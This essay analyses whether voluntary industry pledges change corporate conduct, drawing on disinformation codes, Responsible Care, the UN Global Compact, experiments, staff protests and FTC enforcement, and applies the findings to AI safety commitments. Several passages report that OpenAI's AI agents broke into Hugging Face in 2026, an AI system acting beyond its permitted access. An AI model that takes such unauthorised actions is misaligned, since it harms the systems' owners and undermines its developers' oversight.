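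On 26 September 2023, shortly before Australia's referendum on an Indigenous "Voice" to Parliament, a campaign group noticed that X's users could no longer report political misinformation. The group tried to contact X the next day, according to Reset Tech Australia's *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, and then complained to DIGI. A subcommittee whose members were independent of both DIGI and the signatories decided the case (University of Technology Sydney, 2023). X withdrew from scheduled discussions, citing illness, and sent no documents in its defence, according to Digital Watch's *X expelled from Australia's anti-misinformation code over non-compliance*. In late November the subcommittee found a serious breach, and DIGI removed X as a signatory.

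Delisting was the strongest action DIGI could take against a signatory, and it also ended X's duty to report, as Brookes observed in *Musk shtick*. After that, no rules on misinformation applied to X in Australia, according to UTS (2024). eSafety, the government's online safety regulator, could go further. In a separate matter described in the same article, it fined X more than A$600,000 for not providing information and, when X didn't pay, asked the Federal Court to impose a penalty.

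According to Reset Tech Australia's *Statement on our complaint against Meta*, the subcommittee dismissed the group's next complaint, which alleged that Meta's transparency report had misled Australians about how well its warning labels worked. The group points out that social media companies fund DIGI, though losing a complaint is weak evidence of bias. This complaint was also harder to prove, because anyone with an account could see that X's tool had gone, but only Meta has the data needed to show whether it exaggerated the effect of its labels.

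### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, grouped into six codes. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Under the codes, companies had to keep reducing waste, but each company decided by how much.

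The association relied on peer pressure. It held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where successful companies could help the others and poor performers might feel ashamed. It had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Researchers could look beyond the members' reports because American law had required factories since 1987 to disclose how much of each toxic chemical they released. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used these figures for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below the normal level for its size and type. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

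Members were dirtier than their competitors at the start, and they did not improve faster. In the simplest comparison, their yearly improvement was 0.045 points smaller than non-members', on a scale where companies' yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1989, non-members' yearly reduction in toxic releases grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by about two.

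The industry as a whole cut its toxic releases by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully report large reductions, and anyone who looked only at members would have called Responsible Care a success.

The main rival explanation is that members differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. If they reported their releases more carefully, for example, they would have looked dirtier than they were and had less left to cut. King and Lenox tested for lasting differences by comparing companies with themselves over time. In that test, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, but the result depended on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed it down.

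*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to separate the effect of joining from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. Suppose that Dow joins because local regulators are putting pressure on its plant in New Jersey. Membership then also covers its plant in Louisiana, which is not under that pressure. The paper compares plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners never joined to estimate the effect of membership. It found no overall reduction in pollution per employee between 1988 and 2001. In the final analysis, of 3,278 plants, members' toxic pollution was 15.9% above that of equivalent plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the company's other plants, which may not always be true.

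The findings on accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, a reduction of about 15% from the same baseline. The higher estimate assumes that pressure over pollution pushes companies to join but does not otherwise affect accidents. A company that replaces old equipment to cut pollution may well make its plant safer too, so that estimate may exaggerate the programme's effect.

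Members may have improved on safety because accidents are expensive for the company that has them. An explosion destroys equipment, stops production and leads to lawsuits, so a company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody checks. Toxic releases within the legal limits cost a company much less.

#### What changed when outsiders checked

After the critical findings, the association replaced its codes with a new management system. From 2005 members had to hire accredited outside auditors to certify their systems, with the first audits due by the end of 2007. King claims some of the credit for these changes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing a federal report which concluded that his work with Lenox had helped the programme. The association's reply to the research appears in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution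 problems* (2002).

Two studies compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

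These results don't show that audits are useless. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and a company could pass at any level of emissions. By 2002 government rules covered about three-quarters of what Responsible Care required, up from 13% in 1988, so the audits had less to add. Members also knew about certification three years in advance, so a comparison that starts in 2005 would miss any improvements they made early. Still, the findings are a warning for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who confirms that a company has a procedure for testing its models may change very little unless someone also examines the test results.

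### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000. Companies that join accept ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and promise to publish a yearly report called a Communication on Progress. If a company misses one report, the Compact's website labels it "non-communicating" (Kimbro and Cao, 2011, *Does voluntary corporate citizenship pay?*). After two years without a report, the company faces expulsion.

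The UN has used this sanction often. It had delisted 1,005 companies by October 2009 (Ecotextile News, *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*) and expelled another 657 in 2014 alone (Sustainable Brands, *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*). Of the more than 13,000 companies that had ever joined, 8,300 were still active in 2015, so more than a third were gone (Larsen, 2015, *The delisting dilemma*).

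A company can avoid this penalty by filing a report every year, whether or not it behaves any better. The political scientists Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared members with non-members among almost 3,000 American companies between 2000 and 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on more superficial ones. Companies that performed worse may have been more likely to join, so joining didn't necessarily make them worse, but membership was still a poor guide to good conduct.

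Investors seem to notice missing reports. Amer's event study, *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, compared companies' share prices with the prices predicted from the movement of the whole market. Companies that failed to report lost an average of 1.6% relative to that prediction over five trading days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $160 million, far more than the cost of writing the report.

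A company that stops filing reports may be in trouble for other reasons, and investors may be reacting to those, such as staff cuts or a change of management. The study also measures the effect of the first missed report, not of delisting. By the time the UN expels a company a year later, investors may already have taken the news into account. Many members are also small firms with no traded shares.

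Investors also react to misconduct. Borisova and Rockinger (2016), in *Violating United Nations Global Compact Principles*, studied news of listed companies breaching the Compact's ten principles between 2009 and 2015. Share prices fell significantly on the day of the news, but the losses lasted only where legal or economic costs followed. This suggests that investors were reacting mostly to expected fines and lost sales, and would soon disregard a broken promise that led to neither.

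### Is delisting a penalty or a way out?

Delisting hurts a company only if the company benefits from being listed. A small exporter may need its Global Compact membership to reassure a European customer. X, by contrast, had already shown in its EU report that it cared little about the disinformation codes, and delisting in Australia ended a commitment it was not meeting.

Expulsion can also reduce p, the chance that outsiders notice a breach, because the worst performer no longer has to report. Conveners can limit this effect by keeping the expelled company's name public. Under the UN Global Compact's *Delisting and Rejoining Policy* (2024), the website shows a former member's status as "delisted" and gives the reason. By contrast, eight names disappeared from the European Commission's list of signatories to its AI code in 2026 without explanation.

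The size of a scheme also affects whether its convener is willing to expel anyone. The UN could lose 657 companies in a year and still have thousands. If the White House delisted one of the Accord's six signatories, it would lose a sixth of the scheme's members, and that company might be the one that most needed watching. The threat of delisting is more believable if a worse penalty would follow, such as a regulator's inspection or the loss of government contracts.

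### When did reporting change conduct?

The schemes differ most in who produced the evidence and what stood behind the promise.

| Scheme | Source of the evidence | Pressure behind the promise | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU disinformation code, to 2025 | Platforms' own reports | Publicity | Nobody measured the effect on disinformation |
| EU hate speech code, to 2022 | Notices sent by outside organisations | Publicity and the threat of a law | Removals rose from 28% to about 70%, then fell |
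| Responsible Care, to 2001 | Members' reports; official data on pollution | Other members | Fewer accidents; no faster cuts in pollution |
| Responsible Care with certification | Auditors of management systems | Other members and auditors | No detectable further effect |
| UN Global Compact | Members' own reports | Public labels and delisting | Little sign of better conduct |

Companies changed most clearly where outsiders measured the results themselves, or where keeping the promise also saved money. Peer pressure did not make chemical companies cut pollution faster, even though they met far more often than any group of AI signatories does. The meetings may have helped spread advice on preventing accidents, which companies already had good reason to follow.

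King argues that successful programmes have three features: campaign groups or possible regulation to discipline members, clear and impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. The programme for American nuclear power stations had all three. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the stations' owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members. King and Lenox describe how it twice passed its findings on a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case shut the plant down. They cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute closely and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But he pointed out that there were few companies and that regulation limited competition between them.

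#### What is different about AI

Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has only a few companies, so each can watch the others and customers can tell them apart. But AI developers compete fiercely, and an engineer who tells a rival how her company fixed a safety problem may also help the rival launch sooner. The Accord also has no regulator backing it, as the institute did in the nuclear industry.

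AI also changes much faster than chemical production. King and Lenox could follow the same 246 chemicals for ten years, and they published their findings 11 years after Responsible Care began. A similar study of the Seoul commitments would appear in 2035, long after most of the models it described had gone out of use. Every year, monitors could ask a few of the same questions, such as whether outsiders tested each model before release, and update the list of dangerous capabilities.

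Anyone can report a hateful post and see whether it disappears, and the law forced chemical plants to disclose their releases, but many of the important facts about AI are secret. As with hateful posts, outsiders could test released models. A network of organisations could send every signatory's model the same newly written set of harmful requests every six months and publish how often each model complied. They would need to use ordinary accounts so that companies could not recognise the test. This method can't check promises about model weights or unreleased models. Checking those would require an auditor with access or a legal duty to disclose.

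The biggest difference between these schemes and AI commitments is probably the cost of compliance. Filing a yearly report or deleting a flagged post is cheap, and preventing an explosion pays for itself. Delaying a frontier model for three months could cost its developer a large share of its sales. None of these schemes shows that regular reporting alone has persuaded companies to accept a cost that high. Their record gives more reason to expect AI companies to publish documents and run routine tests than to stop developing a model when a rival is close behind.

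## Do the public, investors and employees punish a broken pledge?

In 2023 anyone could see that Twitter had left many sections of its report under the EU's disinformation code blank, yet the company withdrew from the code. Evidence on whether people with power over a company react to a visible breach comes from laboratory games, opinion surveys, share prices and the actions of AI companies' staff.

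### Is disapproval enough?

Some supporters of pledges hope that criticism from fellow signatories will work even if the critics do nothing else. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, using a game modelled on the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate targets and review one another's progress.

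At the University of Magdeburg in Germany, 195 students played in groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player in the group €0.05. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every player lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, so a group that contributed all 100 chips had no chance of losing the €20.

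Above 50 chips, each red chip cost its owner €1 and brought every player an expected €0.45, with €0.05 from the pool and €0.40 from the lower risk. The group gained €2.25, but the contributor lost €0.55. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it considers delaying a release, because it pays for the delay while everyone shares the added safety.

The players agreed on a group target, pledged individual amounts, and then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

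Grading raised the players' targets more than their contributions. Without it, their average proposed target was 79 chips, and grading after the pledges or at the end raised this by about 13. Contributions rose most, by 19%, when the grading came at the end. This cut the average chance of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%, but even this result was not statistically significant (P = 0.112). With only about ten groups in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so it does not show that grading is useless.

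Players who pledged little gave little, with one exception, but players who pledged a lot were unpredictable. Straight after the pledges, a generous promise earned a better grade. At the end, when everyone could compare pledges with contributions, players who had promised more got worse grades than those who had contributed the same amount after a smaller promise. Players also graded themselves more kindly at the end than others did, at 2.4 on average against 3.6 (lower is better), which is a reason to be wary of self-reports even from people who are not trying to deceive anyone.

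Disapproval did little to change the behavior of free riders, the players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. Other players responded to them mainly by giving less in the second stage. The 11 most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six least successful averaged more than one each. AI companies whose safety frameworks let them relax a safeguard when a rival does could respond in the same way.

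The game leaves out much of what is supposed to make reputation valuable. The players knew one another only by the letters A to E and played for money once, so a bad grade could not lose them future business. But they could see exactly what everyone had contributed, which signatories of AI pledges cannot do.

### Criticism and public opinion

People who negotiate climate agreements expect public criticism to have more effect than this. In a survey of more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts who had registered for UN climate conferences, reported by UC San Diego, 77% agreed with naming and shaming countries by comparing their efforts, and 57% expected it to have a substantial effect. These are predictions by people who have spent years on a system that depends on such pressure.

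*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) measured the reaction of ordinary Americans. In its main experiment, 2,884 adults read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. The experiment randomly varied what the government did next, and half of the participants also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

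| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, the government gained only nine points by keeping its whole promise rather than a fifth of it. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, the gain was about 30 points. Criticism therefore made the biggest difference for a government that had partly kept its promise, as had most of the AI signatories that Wang and colleagues scored.

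Critics can probably have a larger effect on a company that does nothing than the one-point effect on a government that did nothing. Everyone in the survey already knew that the government had passed no laws, whereas an AI company's customers may know nothing about its promises until critics complain.

An apology removed most of the damage. In a follow-up survey of 1,160 people, criticism of the 5% cut lowered the government's approval by eight points instead of 22 when the government said that its critics were right, apologised and promised to do more. Telling other countries not to meddle barely helped. Tingley and Tomz doubt that the public would accept an apology for long if no action followed, and a yearly report would show whether any had. When critics challenged Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies mostly disputed what they had promised, and the experiments did not test that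 response.

These results measure approval, which people can give or withhold without giving anything up. The main analysis also left out people who failed a comprehension test, so the figures reflect how the public would react if it read the news carefully. And the participants were judging their own government after foreigners had criticised it. Companies seem to face something similar. Tingley and Tomz cite experiments in which firms earned goodwill by taking partial steps on the environment and lost some of it when campaigners criticised them, though goodwill does not necessarily lead to sales.

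Making a promise may also affect public opinion. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019), an earlier set of survey experiments, found much higher support for policies to cut emissions when the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the targets were voluntary. A public pledge may give campaigners a standard that people will accept, even if it has no legal force.

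### Would users leave?

No published survey experiment seems to have tested how people react when an AI company breaks a safety promise. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the American public, includes one of the nearest. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel things. Some read a version with safeguards, some read a version without them, and a control group read neither. They then answered on a scale from strong opposition to strong support.

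Among the public, 34% of the control group were opposed, compared with 30% when there were safeguards and 60% when there were none. The absence of safeguards therefore shifted opinion far more than their presence did. If the same applied to pledges, a company would gain little by advertising its tests and lose a good deal if people learned that it had skipped them. But an imaginary employee's worry about a model's feelings is very different from a customer's decision about whether to cancel a subscription.

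Nobody appears to have published figures showing whether users left OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Total revenue would not settle the question, because a company can lose customers over a scandal and still grow. If a developer went from 100 customers to 130 in the six months after a scandal, but would otherwise have reached 140, it lost ten customers to the scandal. Researchers could look for such losses by comparing the developer's growth with that of similar rivals, but they would need monthly figures that private companies rarely release.

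### Business customers have more to lose

Companies that buy AI models have stronger reasons than most members of the public to check a developer's promises, because a faulty model can damage their own business. The evidence that they do so is indirect. For example, some developers that sell mainly to businesses have high transparency scores.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) covers AI incidents at five American financial firms, whose shares lost an average of 21.04% in the short term relative to the returns predicted from market movements. Shares in the industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. With only five firms, a single collapse could explain most of the average loss. If four of them had lost 5% each, for example, the fifth would have lost about 85%.

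Even if the typical loss is much smaller, a bank has good reason to ask whether a developer runs the reliability and security tests it promised, but much less reason to ask about tests for biological weapons.

### Can share prices show a punishment?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares for most of the period since 2023, so there is no daily share price to show how investors reacted to their broken promises. Google, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, but their share prices also reflect advertising, cloud computing and much else, so the effect of a late model card would be noticeable only if it were large.

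The usual way to measure investors' reactions is the event study, which also produced the finding about missed reports to the UN Global Compact. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists three conditions for using it: the company must have traded shares, the announcement must have a public date, and no other important news may arrive at the same time. The result measures what investors expect an event to cost, which may differ from the actual cost. The method also misses breaches that nobody announces.

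AI news creates a further problem because it often affects many companies at once. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a note from the economics consultancy Brattle, warns that the index used for comparison may also have reacted to the news. Suppose a developer's shares fall 6% when it admits a break-in, and the same news pulls a technology index down by 2%. An event study that subtracts the index's movement would attribute only a 4% fall to the news, although the news caused the whole 6%.

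Studies also commonly find a market reaction where there was none. Share prices swing more widely around a dramatic event, so chance movements can pass a standard test for a reaction. The test can also treat falls at several companies on the same day as separate pieces of evidence, even if the same market news caused them all. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, corrects for both problems using incidents from 2012 to 2022 and, unlike earlier research, finds no statistically significant loss across the market. The more serious AI incidents of 2026 were also break-ins, so a confident claim that investors punished them would need the same corrections.

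*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025 into themes and tested whether shares that move with a theme earn different returns. The results varied by theme, and at least one theme affected returns. One of the themes closely follows news about AI governance and regulation, so investors may care about the rules that AI companies face. But the study measured broad exposure to news and cannot show whether investors react when one company breaks a pledge.

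The best-known market reaction to a governance crisis at an AI developer was in the shares of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By midday on Monday, when Altman and most of OpenAI's staff were apparently about to join Microsoft, Jones (2023) calculated for Fortune that Microsoft had gained $63 billion in market value since Friday's close. Much of that gain reversed a fall on Friday afternoon, when the news broke. Investors were betting against the board meant to hold OpenAI to its mission, but they were reacting to who would employ the researchers, so the episode is weak evidence of how they value a safety promise.

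Investors in the Global Compact's members soon disregarded misconduct that led to no legal or economic costs, and nothing in the AI evidence suggests that investors in AI companies are more likely to punish it.

### What staff can do, and what they have done

OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much power staff can have over an AI developer. Bloomberg Law's reporters linked Altman's dismissal to reported disagreements over the ethical use of AI. Almost 95% of OpenAI's workforce joined the revolt against his dismissal (Hood, Hudson and Atkinson, 2023, *OpenAI's Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt*). Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

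The threat worked because nearly all the staff made it, they had one clear demand, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. They also had money at stake. Jones reported that the dismissal had nearly ended a deal for insiders to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Staff who own shares benefit when their employer grows quickly, so they may be less eager to punish a broken pledge that speeds up a release.

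Protests over safety have been smaller or milder. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

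The employees' joint statement drew a remarkable number of signatures for an industry full of rivalries. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and a demand puts little pressure on an employer that is happy to support it. The signatories were mainly pressing Washington. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the break-in might have crossed the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm that it had. The employees had an obvious opportunity to ask whether OpenAI would keep that pledge, but they did not do so in their joint statement.

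The staff had reason to appeal to the government, since experts told Nolan that no developer could credibly slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The break-in may have done more to cause that pause than anything the staff signed.

Nearly a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names. A copy of the list posted that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Some may have disliked publicity, but others may have worried about their jobs even when their bosses had signed.

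That autumn OpenAI gave them more cause for worry by firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after its security team had examined their phones. The company said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, colleagues who are thinking of telling an outsider about a broken promise now know they could lose their jobs.

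#### Do resignations change anything?

Resignations have a mixed record. *AI safety shake-up* (Maura Barrett, 2026) reports that several researchers working on safeguards publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Eight days after the report, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The company must have been drafting the new policy for some time, but the departures did not stop it.

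The response to a resignation in September was more promising. A researcher left Anthropic warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and this time important colleagues who were staying publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Three days after that report, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He may have planned this earlier, and the summer's break-ins also gave him a reason to do it. Still, the endorsements showed Anthropic's managers that other employees shared the researcher's concern.

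David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn and called for safeguards like those of the nuclear industry. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Six weeks later OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, on terms that fell short of what Altman had promised.

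Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that developers respond to criticism partly because they fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. The argument is plausible, but Wiblin campaigns for more pressure of this kind and gives no figures on recruitment.

A developer could easily compare researchers' job-offer acceptance rates and departures in the six months before and after a scandal. Without these figures, there is reason to doubt that recruitment is a strong check. A researcher who leaves one developer over safety will find that most employers offering similar work have made weaker promises or broken their own. Some researchers may prefer to stay and argue. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that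 researchers and executives at both companies disagreed over whether to keep developing the most advanced models.

### When the customer wants the limit removed

Governments are large potential customers, and a ministry could refuse to buy from a company that breaks its pledges. But in the clearest case so far, a government pushed for fewer restrictions instead. In early 2026 the US Department of War demanded permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to an open letter signed by hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that Anthropic refused and that the signatories urged their own leaders to do the same.

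OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The employees wrote in the letter that the government was trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter was an attempt at monitoring, since each company's staff wanted to know whether the others would hold firm.

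The companies set these limits themselves, not under the White House or Seoul pledges, so the case does not show how a government buyer would treat a breach of those pledges. It does show that a buyer can use its power to weaken a safety promise as easily as to enforce it. The signatories of the AI Elections Accord readily answered a senator, which suggests that officials have more influence when they might write laws.

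### Whose reaction matters most?

The evidence of influence over AI developers is strongest for employees. In 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed the board's removal of the chief executive within days, and no customer boycott or fall in share price appears to have had a comparable effect at a leading developer. But there is much less evidence that employees can make a company keep a safety promise that it finds expensive. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its computing power even though its leaders resigned.

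That judgement rests on a handful of dramatic episodes, which are weaker evidence of cause than the experiments. Tingley and Tomz could be confident that criticism lowered approval because the people who read it were chosen at random, which was not true of the companies that faced staff revolts. But the experiments involved students playing for at most €38.50 and survey participants who risked nothing, and neither group had to choose between a safety promise and a product they needed.

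Business customers are probably the next most likely to punish a broken pledge, because they can refuse to sign a contract and want to avoid losses of their own, though nobody has measured how often they refuse. Investors are likely to react when a breach leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost sales. The public can turn against a company that has kept half of its promise, but an apology may win many people back.

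If employees put the most pressure on companies to keep their pledges, the contents of a report matter even if few outsiders read it. When a developer publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety research, its staff can compare that figure with what they see at work and object inside the company before anyone has to resign or call a reporter.

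## What does the law add to a voluntary pledge?

A voluntary pledge carries no fines or lawsuits itself, but the law can still expose a company that breaks one to both. A consumer-protection agency may treat a broken public promise as deception, a regulator may use a voluntary code to judge whether a company is meeting a binding duty, and a legislature may copy the promise into a statute.

### When does breaking a pledge deceive customers?

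In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the companies had made their 2023 commitments in public, so breaking them could expose the companies to enforcement under Section 5.

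The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product. The FTC counts "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it has found deceptive. It does not have to prove that anyone was actually misled, as the car-dealer magazine F&I and Showroom explains, or that anyone was injured, according to the advertisers' association ANA (2025).

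Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer that hired its auditor late, promises on its sales page to test every major model for cyberattack skills before release, and then skips the tests. The FTC would have a fairly strong case, because Larkfield made a specific claim to customers, and under the 1983 statement the FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material.

The case is weaker if Larkfield only signed a pledge at the White House and never mentioned it to customers. The FTC (2016) limits its deception policy to commercial speech, and Larkfield's lawyers would argue that a promise to a president is political speech. They would also argue that nobody buys a writing assistant because its developer tests for biological weapons. An FTC lawyer could answer that a bank buying software cares about security tests, but would need evidence that customers care about the less commercial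 promises.

Vague wording also protects the company, because it is hard to mislead a reasonable consumer with a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Dropping a promise openly protects it too. After Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would no longer promise to pause, customers could hardly claim that they still believed it would. Section 5 therefore works best against a company that still advertises a promise it no longer keeps. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since their lawyers will want to delete the dates and numbers that make a pledge checkable.

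### How the FTC has handled privacy promises

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises for years, mostly about personal data. Before 2015, American companies could certify to the US Commerce Department that they followed a set of European privacy principles called Safe Harbor. Joining was voluntary, but falsely claiming membership was deceptive. In January 2014 the FTC settled with twelve companies, including three American football teams, that still claimed to be certified after letting their certification lapse. Anyone could check such a claim against a public list.

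The Federal Trade Commission has also pursued a company over an industry code. In 2011 it ordered Google not to misrepresent its privacy practices. A year later Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by placing tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser after telling users it would not. The complaint also cited Google's claim to follow the code of an advertising industry group. The penalty equaled about four hours of Google's revenue that year, which was about $50 billion.

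The law can also penalize a verifier that breaks its promises. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked each site every year. The FTC found more than 1,000 cases in which it had not, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 in 2014. Auditors who claim to have checked AI companies more thoroughly than they did could face the same charge of deceiving the public.

These cases usually began without a fine. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court to stop a violation (Fair, 2019). The agency also used it to recover money until the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. A first deception now usually leads to an order, which often lasts 20 years and sometimes requires regular outside assessments. A company that breaks the order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, which add up quickly when millions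 of users are involved.

Facebook's case shows how long enforcement can take. In 2009 it made public some information that users had set as private. It settled in 2011 without a fine, the settlement order became final in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking that order. The fine was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, but it came ten years after the original breach, and most AI models go out of use much sooner than that.

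The FTC has one remedy that would hurt an AI developer more quickly, which is ordering it to delete its models. Everalbum, a photo app, had promised to delete the pictures of users who closed their accounts but kept them. In 2021 the FTC made it delete those pictures and the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. Losing a frontier model would cost far more than most fines. But Everalbum built its models from data it had misused, while a developer that skips a safety test has still built its model lawfully, so a court might find it more natural to order the tests.

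### The inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026, the day after six companies signed the White House Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026).

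The request for marketing materials matters most for pledges, because it would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with their records. None of the published accounts mentions the White House or Seoul commitments, so there is no sign yet that the agency is treating a broken pledge as an offence in itself.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands and that the inquiry also covers METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both used to analyse incidents. An inquiry is not an accusation, and by early November the agency had taken no action against either company.

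Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on the day the demand for testimony became known. Without having been fined, it warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Once a developer has public shareholders, misleading them about its safety work can also lead to lawsuits under securities law, which is another way a pledge can have legal consequences.

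The FTC is not neutral between the government and the companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the task force that met the Accord's signatories in December. President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in 2025, and Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, a Reuters story, reports that only two of the agency's five seats are filled, both by Republicans. An agency this close to the convener might hesitate to prove that self-policing had failed, or might press hardest on companies that had fallen out with the White House.

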